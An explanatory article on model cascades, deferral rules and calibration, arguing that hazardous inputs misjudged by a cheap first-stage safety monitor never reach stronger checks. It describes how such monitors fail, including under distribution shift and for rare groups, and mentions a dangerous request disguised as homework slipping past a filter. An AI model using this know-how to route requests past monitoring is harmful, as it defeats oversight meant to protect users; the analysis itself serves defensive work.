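# Model cascades and learning to defer: when hazardous inputs stay with the weakest model

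## How a cascade decides which model answers

A model cascade is a sequence of machine-learning models in which a cheap model runs on every input and a more expensive one runs on only some. Developers build cascades to save time and money. Large models are slow and expensive, and many inputs are easy enough that a small model often does just as well. The more expensive component may also be a person, such as a radiologist who closely reads only the scans that software has marked as doubtful.

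The cheap model is the *first stage*, and the stronger model or person is the *second stage*. To *escalate* or defer an input is to pass it from the first stage to the second. A *kept input* is one that the first stage answers or clears on its own. A *deferral rule* determines whether each input is kept or escalated, usually by comparing a *confidence score* with a threshold. The score is a number that a model attaches to its output, meant to show how likely the output is to be right.

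*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest rule. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) gives each class a probability, and the highest probability is its confidence score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the cascade returns the first model's prediction; otherwise it runs the next model. This rule uses no information about the second model, although the best rule for two models also depends on how likely the second is to be right. Developers can instead train a deferral rule on data about the second model, which researchers call learning to defer.

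Much of the theory comes from *selective prediction*, in which a single model may abstain when its confidence is low. *Coverage* is the share of inputs the model keeps, meaning those on which it does not abstain, and the *error among kept inputs* is the share of those it gets wrong. A model that keeps 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of them wrong has a coverage of 80% and an error among kept inputs of 5%. *Odds Law* (2026) treats escalation as abstention with a fallback, so results about abstention also apply to escalation. For example, if the confidence score equals the model's true chance of being right, a stricter threshold never raises the error among kept inputs.

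The error among kept inputs weights all mistakes equally, so it is a poor measure of safety. A *hazardous input* is one whose mishandling causes serious harm, such as a dangerous request to a chatbot or a scan that shows cancer. Hazardous inputs are usually rare. If the first stage misjudges one with high confidence, it keeps the input, and the component that could have caught the mistake never receives it.

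### Cascades that answer, cascades that monitor, and routers

In a cascade that answers, the first model produces an answer and the deferral rule decides whether the user gets it. The rule can use the answer and the probabilities the model gave to the alternatives. If the rule keeps an input that the first model got wrong, the user receives the wrong answer.

In a monitoring cascade, a separate model writes the answers, and the cascade only checks the exchanges for danger. The first stage clears exchanges that look harmless and escalates the rest to a stronger check. If it clears a dangerous exchange, that exchange goes through without reaching the stronger check.

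A *router* picks the model for a request before any model has answered, so it can't use the confidence of an answer to decide. Routing is not strictly a cascade, because the strong model may be the only one that runs. But a risky request sent to the weaker model, like an input that the weak model keeps in a cascade, gets no further review unless the developer adds a check.

### Early cascades: finding faces

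*Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the best-known early cascade, which detects faces in images. The detector examines small windows at every position and scale in an image. There are tens of thousands of these windows, and nearly all of them contain no face. Each window enters a chain of 38 classifiers, any of which can reject it and end its processing. The first classifier computes a single feature of the window (a difference in brightness between neighbouring rectangles), the second computes 10, and the whole chain computes 6,061. On a test set with 507 faces among 75 million windows, the detector computed an average of 10 features per window and ran about 15 times faster than the detector of Rowley and colleagues, which itself used a fast, less accurate network to prescreen images for a slower one.

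In such a design, the early stages need a low false negative rate, which Viola and Jones called the "key measure" of the approach. This rate, also known as the *miss rate*, is the share of wanted or hazardous inputs that a classifier dismisses as uninteresting or harmless. Viola and Jones therefore deliberately loosened the early thresholds. A classifier with two features let through every face in their validation data, but also 40% of the windows without a face.

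In a companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones observed that their standard training algorithm minimises overall error and gives no extra weight to missed faces. They altered it so that a missed face counted several times as much as a false alarm. At a detection rate of 91%, this change halved the number of false alarms.

Misses accumulate along a cascade. If each of 38 classifiers passed 99% of the faces that reached it, only 0.99³⁸, or 68%, would survive to the end, because later classifiers can't recover a face that an earlier one rejected. Viola and Jones met this limit when they tried to raise their detection rate by loosening the final stage. Once that stage accepts everything, the rate can rise further only if earlier stages are loosened too. The stages were also tuned on upright faces seen from the front, and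 the tuning holds only for such faces, so the cascade tends to reject a face in profile early.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention *c*, where *c* is less than one half. *Chow's rule*, which Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, restate for any number of classes, is to abstain when the highest class probability is below 1 − *c*, and otherwise to answer with that class. (At exactly 1 − *c* the two choices cost the same.)

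If the highest class probability is *p*, answering is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is 1 − *p*. Abstaining has a loss of *c* for every input. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss exactly when 1 − *p* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier should answer only when it has a better than 80% chance of being right.

Safety problems need a stricter threshold, because a missed hazard does far more harm than a needless escalation. *Odds Law* gives a rule with separate penalties for abstaining, *c*(abstain), and for being wrong, *c*(error). Under this rule, a model commits to an answer only if its probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*(abstain)/*c*(error). If clearing a hazardous request is 1,000 times as bad as escalating it, the threshold is 0.999. The first stage should then keep a request as harmless only if the chance of hazard is below one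 in a thousand.

The rule assumes that *p* is the true probability, but a model supplies only an estimate. Suppose that *c* = 0.2 and that a request has a 30% chance of being hazardous, but the model estimates 5%. Under the rule, the expected loss from clearing the request is 0.05, so the model keeps it. The true expected loss is 0.30, which is more than the loss from escalating. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

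The requirement is a little weaker than it sounds, because an estimate does damage only when it puts an input on the wrong side of the threshold. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with *c* = 0.2, the difference between probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 doesn't matter, since the classifier should answer in both cases. They use this to train classifiers that learn which side an input falls on without estimating the probability, partly because deep neural networks often estimate probabilities badly. This helps little with a hazardous input that the first stage confidently classifies as harmless, because that input is on the wrong side of the threshold.

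Moving the threshold may not help either. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, describe a case with two overlapping classes in which the estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other. The classifier then accepts some inputs it should reject where the estimates are too high, and rejects some it should accept where they are too low. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, so no single threshold corrects both. Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class.

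They tried a separate threshold for each class on 10,944 pixels from satellite-style images of English farmland, sorted into five kinds of field. Accuracy was higher than with Chow's single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. The size of the gain is doubtful, since they tuned the thresholds on the test pixels, and five thresholds can always fit a given set at least as well as one. In a cascade that guards against rare hazards, per-class thresholds are also hard to set, because each one requires labelled examples of its class, and the developer has the fewest examples of the hazards.

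### Calibration, and what an average can hide

*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses weather forecasts as an example. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Similarly, a classifier that labels ten pictures with a confidence of 0.7 each is calibrated at that level if seven labels are right, and overconfident if only four are.

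The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ (bin size ÷ total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The weighting can hide a model's failure on a rare class. Pavlovic describes a set of ten pictures with seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that labels every picture "cat" with confidence 0.7 has a calibration error of zero, yet it never identifies the toad. The same can happen with a safety monitor. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, a monitor that gives every request a hazard probability of 0.1% is perfectly calibrated on average but catches none of the hazardous requests.

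The standard calibration measure also misses less extreme failures. It considers only the class with the highest probability, which for a safety monitor is nearly always "harmless". It also records absolute gaps, so it stays small when a tiny probability is wrong by a large factor, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes. Suppose a monitor assigns a 0.1% probability of hazard to a group of requests of which 1% are hazardous. The gap is less than one percentage point, but the hazard is ten times as common as the score implies. With a threshold of 0.1%, such errors can change the decision.

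Classifiers tend to give worse probabilities for rare classes. Wallace and Dahabreh (2012), in *Class Probability Estimates are Unreliable for Imbalanced Data*, found that classifiers trained on imbalanced data systematically underestimated the probability that members of the rare class belonged to it, even where overall calibration looked good. *Calibrate* (2022) reports what looks like the reverse, with predictions of the rare class becoming overconfident as the imbalance grew. The two results are compatible because Wallace and Dahabreh looked at inputs that truly belong to the rare class, whereas *Calibrate* grouped inputs by their predicted probability. In a cascade, hazard scores that are too high cause needless escalations, which show up on the bill, but scores that are too low leave hazardous inputs with the first stage and add no charge that would reveal the error.

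Averages can also hide opposite errors on easy and hard inputs. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to answer questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Across all question sets, the estimates averaged 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, then estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth. The correct probabilities came from US life tables. For the narrowest margin, the models estimated 34.2% when the correct probability was 9.6%, and for the widest, they estimated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

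The cheaper kind of model did worse on that test. The five models sold as "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Claude Haiku 3, a small, inexpensive model, put its chance of success at 79.8% on average when its real chance was 53.0%, and its confidence hardly fell as the questions became harder. Such a score is almost useless for deciding when to defer. These models are old now, but a cascade puts its cheapest model first, where poor calibration does the most harm.

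Overconfidence comes partly from the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after this training on a multiple-choice test. The small model Qwen3 4B went from 68% to 73% correct, but its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. In a cascade that answers questions, the first stage normally rates its own answers. Presenting the answer as the user's brought confidence closer to accuracy without retraining, so it is easy to try.

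### Distribution shift

A developer measures calibration on a particular set of inputs, so it can fail under *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. Suppose a filter learned its probabilities when 1% of requests were hazardous, then an attack method spreads online and the share rises to 10%. If hazardous and harmless requests each look as they did before, Bayes' rule multiplies every request's odds of being hazardous by (10/90) ÷ (1/99), which is 11. A request that the filter scores at 5% now has a 37% chance of being hazardous. With *c* = 0.2, Chow's rule keeps this request if it uses the old score, although it would escalate the request if it used the true probability.

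This type of shift, in which the classes change in frequency but not in appearance, is called *label shift*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to small, fast models such as spam filters, works through a similar case in which accuracy drops modestly while the calibration error rises from 0.01 to 0.15. Someone who watches only accuracy could easily miss the change. An operator who knows the new share of hazardous inputs can correct for the shift with the same simple arithmetic on the odds as above.

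The inputs often change after a model is trained. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) gives the examples of a diagnostic model applied to a different population of patients and of photographs taken in different light. The relation between input and correct answer stays the same, but the model saw few such inputs in training, and a model calibrated on the old inputs is frequently miscalibrated on the new ones. Correcting the scores after training is a common remedy. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that for current image classifiers this works well on familiar and mildly altered pictures, but can leave calibration worse than no correction when the shift is severe.

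*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier results, including a finding by Wiles and colleagues that larger models and larger training sets tend to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. A cascade may miss the benefit of its larger model, because that model gets an unfamiliar input only if the smaller one's score is low enough to escalate it.

### The safety bottleneck

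An invented example shows how a shift in inputs can affect a cascade. A service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The first stage escalates 5% of the harmless requests, or 49,950. On familiar data, it also escalates 900 of the hazardous requests and keeps the other 100. It mishandles half of the hazardous requests it keeps, and the second stage mishandles 2% of those it receives. After the inputs shift, the first stage escalates only 400 hazardous requests, while the other rates stay the same.

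| | Familiar data | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests escalated | 900 | 400 |
| Hazardous requests kept | 100 | 600 |
| Mishandled by the first stage (50%) | 50 | 300 |
| Mishandled by the second stage (2%) | 18 | 8 |
| Mishandled in all | 68 | 308 |
| Mishandled in all, with a perfect second stage | 50 | 300 |
| Share of all requests escalated | 5.09% | 5.04% |

The harm has more than quadrupled. A developer who responds by replacing the second stage with a flawless one prevents 8 of the 308 failures. In general, if *H* is the number of hazardous inputs, *k* the share of them that the first stage keeps, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ the rates at which the two stages mishandle the hazardous inputs left to them, then

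mishandled = *H* × [*k* × *e*₁ + (1 − *k*) × *e*₂]

A better second stage reduces only *e*₂, so the term *H* × *k* × *e*₁ remains. A cascade has a **safety bottleneck** when harm from inputs the first stage keeps sets a floor that no improvement to the second stage can lower. In the example, the floor is 50 on familiar data and 300 after the shift. To lower it, the first stage must keep fewer hazardous inputs or better handle the ones it keeps. A stricter threshold helps only with hazardous inputs whose scores are near the old threshold, not with those the first stage scores as almost certainly harmless.

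The figures an operator is most likely to watch do not reveal the problem. The escalation rate changes by only 0.05 percentage points, because nearly all escalated requests are harmless, and an ordinary change in traffic could easily move it that much. The second stage's failures even fall, from 18 to 8, because fewer hazardous requests reach it. The evidence is in the requests the first stage keeps, but only 600 of those 949,650 are hazardous, or about one in 1,580. An auditor sampling them at random would have to read about 16,000 to find ten hazardous ones.

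## Abstaining on low confidence can fail the worst-served group

To reduce the mistakes a first stage keeps, a developer can raise its confidence threshold so that it escalates more inputs. This works on average because models tend to be right more often when they are more confident. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that for the kinds of input a model already handles worst, accuracy among kept inputs may barely improve, or even fall, as the model abstains more. They studied single models that abstain, but the finding also applies to cascades.

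### Misleading features and the groups they harm

The problem starts with *spurious correlations*, in which a feature accompanies the right answer in most of the training data but does not make that answer right. For example, doctors often treat pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) with a chest tube, so many chest X-rays that show the fluid also show a tube. A model trained to detect the fluid can score well in training by detecting the tube instead, and then fail on patients who have fluid but no tube. Detection matters most for these patients, because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

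Jones and colleagues chose five datasets on which earlier work had found models relying on misleading features. They divided each dataset into groups, one for every combination of correct answer and misleading feature.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Group with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Tell blond from other hair in photos | Gender | Blond men |
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Land or water in the background | Waterbirds on land |
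| CheXpert-device | Detect pleural effusion in X-rays | Chest tube or other support device | Effusion without a device |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention Christianity |
| MultiNLI | Judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | Negation words such as "never" | "Neither" pairs with a negation word |

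In the first four datasets, the worst group was also the smallest, at 0.9% to 4.9% of the training examples. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds showed a waterbird on land. Some of the datasets were built to exaggerate the problem. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, and Jones and colleagues selected the X-rays so that in 90% of the training images, a device and effusion were either both present or both absent.

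They trained standard image and text models to minimise average error, without giving the models group labels. They then raised the confidence threshold step by step and plotted an *accuracy–coverage curve* for each group, which shows accuracy among kept inputs against coverage.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy did not consistently rise. On CelebA, accuracy for blond men started below 50% and fell further. On Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, it rose from 65% at full coverage to 75% at half coverage, but the next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

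Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a *group-agnostic reference*, a hypothetical selection that keeps as many right and wrong answers as the model does but picks them at random, regardless of group. On every dataset, the model did worse than the reference on the worst group.

### Why right answers can go first

To explain the curves, Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a *margin*. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale where 0 is a coin toss. For two classes, the size is half the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the predicted class. The margin is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong, so confident correct answers lie far to the right, confident mistakes far to the left, and near-guesses near 0.

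A threshold τ removes the strip between −τ and τ, which leaves

accuracy among kept inputs = (share with margin above τ) ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Raising the confidence threshold τ slightly discards some right answers and some wrong ones. Accuracy rises only if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. It usually does, because most mistakes have low confidence. In a group whose mistakes are confident, the right answers are the ones with low confidence, so raising τ removes them first and accuracy falls.

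An invented example has 1,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to a badly served group.

| Confidence | Group, right | Group, wrong | Others, right | Others, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 30 | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| 70–90% | 20 | 10 | 200 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 10 | 25 | 550 | 10 |

With no abstention, the model answers 60% of the group's inputs correctly and 87% of all inputs. A confidence threshold of 70% removes half of the group's right answers but only an eighth of its wrong ones, so accuracy in the group drops to 46% while overall accuracy rises to 91%. At a threshold of 90%, accuracy is 29% in the group and 94% overall. The group-agnostic reference would have kept about 39 right and 11 wrong answers from the group, for an accuracy of 78%.

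The number of mistakes the model keeps in the group still falls, from 40 to 25, and a stricter threshold can never raise it. So if the second stage is reliable, escalating more inputs does reduce harm in a cascade, even for this group, but very inefficiently. Of the 65 inputs from the group that go to the second stage, the first stage had already got 50 right, so escalation catches only 15 mistakes. Escalating 65 of the group's inputs at random would have caught 26 on average.

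### When abstention helps and when it hurts

Jones and colleagues proved how accuracy changes with the threshold τ when margins have a symmetric distribution and the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, as it is for the bell curve and many other common shapes. If the model gets at least half of a group right at full coverage, accuracy rises steadily as τ increases. If it gets less than half right, as in CelebA, accuracy falls steadily. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1, accuracy rises from 84% to 96% as τ goes from 0 to 1. With a mean of −0.25, it falls from 40% to 32%.

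The invented group starts at 60% accuracy and still gets worse because its margins are skewed by many confident mistakes. Above 50% accuracy, the theory also predicts improvement when the distribution leans towards confident right answers, but it doesn't guarantee this when there is a tail of confident mistakes. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device had such a tail. The models got more than half of each group right, and accuracy rose and then fell as coverage shrank.

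Abstention can help a group but widen its gap with the others under much milder conditions. Jones and colleagues proved that if the worst group's margins have the same bell-like shape as everyone else's but are shifted lower, the group never does better than under the group-agnostic reference, whatever the threshold. More generally, when accuracy is above 50% everywhere, a group with eight times the error rate of the others can match the reference only if borderline inputs are at least eight times as dense in it. That rarely happened in simulations with bell curves.

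*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) reports results that fit the 50% rule well. It tests image models that classify a picture by comparing it with short text descriptions. The models were tested on Waterbirds twice, first with the names of 200 species as descriptions and then with only "waterbird" and "landbird". They were much less accurate with the two-word set. The paper also uses NICO++, which has photos of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as on grass or in dim light. The table gives the error among kept inputs for OpenAI's CLIP model, first the average and then the worst group.

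| Target coverage | Waterbirds, species names | Waterbirds, two names | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.6% / 30.6% | 27.9% / 57.2% | 11.4% / 18.0% |
| 80% | 9.8% / 28.1% | 26.0% / 58.9% | 6.6% / 11.3% |
| 70% | 6.9% / 24.0% | 24.6% / 60.8% | 3.8% / 6.6% |

Where the model got more than half of the worst group wrong, abstaining raised that group's error rate while lowering the average. The same was true of the other two models, whose worst-group error rose in the two-name test, where it was above 50%, and fell in the other tests. Abstention does not always widen gaps, since on NICO++ the worst group's error fell almost as fast as the average.

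Sahoo and colleagues traced part of the problem to the confidence score, which was the gap between the scores of the two most likely classes. Moving a bird from a land background to a water background, or the reverse, changed this score about 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as swapping one background for another of the same type, so high confidence partly reflected a match between bird and background. Choosing another score is not a dependable fix. Using the raw value for the top class made CLIP abstain more evenly across groups on Waterbirds, but at 80% coverage it raised the average error there by 2.3 points, and on NICO++ it raised the worst group's error by 5.4 points.

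### Training for the worst group

If large gaps in accuracy at full coverage cause this failure, training can try to close them before abstention is added. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Blond men are under 1% of those examples, so classifying them correctly barely lowers the average. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

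When Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group DRO, full-coverage accuracy became much more even across groups. The worst groups' accuracy rose consistently as the models abstained more, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The margin distributions of the worst group and the whole population also became similar, though group DRO doesn't aim at that directly. On MultiNLI, accuracy in two groups still dropped at very low coverage, largely because of labeling errors. Of the 20 most confident examples from those groups, 17 had the wrong label.

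The main limitation is that someone must know the groups in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and that concentrating on the group with the highest loss can still yield a biased classifier. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) adds that the method remains vulnerable when inputs shift within a group, which is common in small groups because a few examples represent the group poorly. Safety filter developers face both problems, since attackers invent kinds of input that nobody has labelled.

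### Language models across languages

Language models show a milder form of the pattern, and the badly served groups are often speakers of particular languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option of a question, a format that suits routers and safety filters. For each model, they found the confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on the English inputs it kept. The same threshold gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The models abstained more in Tamil, keeping 80% of inputs against 85% in English, but not nearly enough to maintain 95% accuracy. The gap in overconfidence was largest for safety questions in Swahili, at 11.6 points above English.

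Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*. They sent voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial models and kept the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna met that threshold on 59% of the English requests but only 27% of the Javanese ones, yet the error rate among kept inputs never exceeded 8.2% for any model in any language. The badly served groups therefore had more requests escalated rather than more mistakes. On a task like MultiNLI, however, the error rate among kept inputs reached 29% in Urdu. Du and colleagues likewise found large losses in judging inference and toxicity, and almost none in recognising a text's topic. Safety filtering is closer to judging toxicity, so the voice-assistant result may not carry over to it.

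Extra escalations can also do harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) considers lenders whose software withholds uncertain predictions and leaves those applications to a loan officer. Applicants from under-represented groups would get this slower and less consistent treatment more often, which the article argues could be unlawful discrimination in the UK. It favours showing the officer the prediction with a warning, though it is uncertain whether that leads to better decisions.

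Better calibration alone does not solve the problem. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested small and medium-sized open models on a knowledge test in 16 African languages. To keep its error rate at its English level, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. If confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 50.8%. Recalibrating the scores cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share of questions the models could answer, because this kind of recalibration changes the scores but not their order. Confidence still ranked answers better than chance, even though the models got fewer than half of the questions right. The 50% rule for symmetric margins therefore does not describe every badly served group.

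Setting a separate threshold for each group is another remedy, but it sharply reduces coverage. Du and colleagues could restore 95% accuracy in Tamil, but coverage fell to 60%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for groups of questions defined by subject and difficulty. With a single threshold, models exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. With group thresholds, two of three models never exceeded it in 500 trials on a science test, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 points. On a harder test, the same two models either abstained on everything or still slightly exceeded the budget.

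A tighter error limit also requires many more labelled examples from each group. To show with 95% confidence that a group's error among kept inputs is below 10%, a developer needs at least 29 kept examples with no mistakes. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer needs nearly 3,000.

### Hazardous inputs as a badly served group

Two of the worst-served groups in the study by Jones and colleagues consisted of hazardous inputs: patients with untreated fluid around the lung, and toxic comments that mention Christianity. In both groups, a feature that usually accompanies harmless inputs led the model to misclassify them. A dangerous request written like a homework question could mislead a filter in the same way. Hazardous inputs are also rare, so ordinary training puts little weight on classifying them correctly.

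The comparison is starker in a monitoring cascade, because the first stage keeps an input only when it classifies it as harmless. Every hazardous input it keeps is therefore a mistake, so its accuracy on those inputs is zero at any threshold. A stricter threshold may still reduce how many it keeps.

A guarantee that holds overall can fail nearly every member of a rare class. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) studied this in drug screening with *conformal prediction*, a method that gives each input a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. A set with one label is a confident verdict, and a set with both labels amounts to abstaining. On a dataset in which 8% of the compounds had failed clinical trials because they were toxic, the method met its 90% target overall, but only 4.2% of the toxic compounds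 had "toxic" in their set. Harmless compounds were about 12 times as common, so exceeding the target by 7 points on them offset a shortfall of 86 points on the toxic ones.

A separate threshold for each class raised the figure for toxic compounds to 94.6%, although each test had only about 28 of them. The average set grew from 0.99 labels to 1.75. Since there are only two labels, at least three-quarters of all compounds must have received both, and a cascade would have had to escalate those compounds.

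## Cascades of models that answer questions

Escalating more inputs helps only if the second stage does better with them. In a cascade of models that answer questions, the larger model makes mistakes too, so a good deferral rule has to compare the two models, and the first model's confidence score gives information about only the first.

Cascades of language models became popular in 2023 with FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou built to cut the cost of using commercial models. FrugalGPT sends a question to one model after another. A small separate model scores each answer based on the text of the question and the answer, and the system returns the first answer that scores high enough. According to *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026), FrugalGPT's developers reported savings of up to 98.3% compared with a single strong model, with only a minor loss of performance.

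### The best rule for two models

In the same year, Jitkrittum and colleagues, at Google Research, worked out when a two-model cascade should escalate. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a run of the second model cost *c*. For a given input, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the true probabilities that the first and second models answer correctly. Keeping the input has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₁. Escalating it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*₂ + *c*, because the cascade pays for the second model and that model may also be wrong. Escalating is better when 1 − *p*₂ + *c* < 1 − *p*₁, or

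*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*

The cascade should therefore escalate when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of running it. This rule minimises the expected loss on every input, so no other rule has a lower expected loss overall. If the second model is always right, *p*₂ is 1 and the rule becomes *p*₁ < 1 − *c*, which is Chow's rule with escalation in place of abstention.

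A confidence threshold depends only on *p*₁. Suppose *c* = 0.1. On one question, the first model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and the second model has a 45% chance. On another, their chances are 60% and 95%. A confidence threshold of 50% escalates the first question, where the second model adds 5 points, and leaves the other with the first model, where escalating would have added 35. Both decisions are wrong, even though the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

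The two rules agree when sorting inputs by *p*₁ puts them in the same order as sorting them by *p*₁ − *p*₂. Each threshold on confidence then escalates the same inputs as some value of *c* would. This happens, for example, when the second model has the same chance of being right on every input, whether that chance is 100% or 90%.

Jitkrittum and colleagues note that the analysis extends easily to errors with unequal costs. If mishandling an input costs *w* instead of 1, the cascade should escalate when *w* × (*p*₂ − *p*₁) > *c*. With *w* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.1, an advantage of just over 0.01 percentage points justifies escalation. But to use this, the deferral rule must recognise that the input is hazardous, and the first stage may misjudge that.

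### Three settings where confidence fails

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three settings in which the second model's accuracy varies between inputs. They compared confidence thresholds with learned rules, which estimate the second model's advantage without running it. The best known of these rules uses a small neural network trained on held-out examples. The training target is 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. The network's inputs are the first model's predicted class, its ten highest probabilities and the entropy of its probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread.

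The first setting has a *specialist* as its second model. The first model was trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. The second was trained on every photo from the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the rest. When it was trained on all the rest, escalating by confidence did about as well as using the learned rules. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, escalating by confidence sent photos of other things to a model trained on little except dogs. The learned rules escalated mainly dog photos and were more accurate, especially when the cascade escalated few photos.

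In the second setting, the training labels were noisy. Jitkrittum and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, and gave random labels to the training photos in 10 or 25 of them. Both models were then close to guessing on the affected classes. Confidence was low there, so many of the photos that the threshold rule escalated were ones the second model couldn't classify either. The learned rules left those photos with the first model and escalated others instead. They also outperformed the threshold rule on another image set, in which 60% of the labels were wrong.

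The third setting is a distribution shift. The models were trained on 500 photos from each of 50 or 25 common classes but only 50 from each of the rest, then tested on all 100 classes in equal proportion. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and the learned rule escalated more inputs from them. The rule's advantage over confidence grew with the imbalance in training. This setting is the closest of the three to the problem of hazardous inputs, which may also be rare in training and more common in use. But the rare classes still appeared in training, and Jitkrittum and colleagues left entirely unfamiliar inputs to later work.

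A learned rule can also overfit. When the specialist had 8% of the photos without dogs, its advantage became harder to predict, and the learned rule did well on its training examples but not on new ones. The rule overfit even though its network had 10,000 training examples and only two small hidden layers. A developer who wants a rule for hazardous inputs will usually have far fewer examples of them.

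When both models are likely to get an input wrong, leaving it with the first model saves money, but the user still receives an answer that is probably wrong. For a hazardous input, the cascade needs a third option, such as declining to answer or passing the input to a person.

### Predicting whether escalation will help

Later tests on language models found smaller gains from learned rules. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested nine confidence scores on five question sets. Cascades of at most two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model for the same budget. Two of the scores used the same target as Jitkrittum and colleagues, the difference in correctness between the two models. The better of these two on each question set ranged from 0.4 points worse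 to 0.7 points better than the best score taken directly from token probabilities.

Bouchard also derived a formula that explains why a good confidence score may be of little use. It relies on the *AUROC*, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the accuracies of the two models, and let AUROC₁ and AUROC₂ measure how well the first model's score predicts whether each model is right. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random is

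gain = *a*₁(1 − *a*₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − *a*₂(1 − *a*₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, the second is right 80% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to whether the second model is right, the average gain is 7.2 points. If the score predicts the second model's mistakes as well as it predicts the first's, the gain is only 2.4 points. This happens when a low score mainly indicates a hard question, which both models tend to get wrong.

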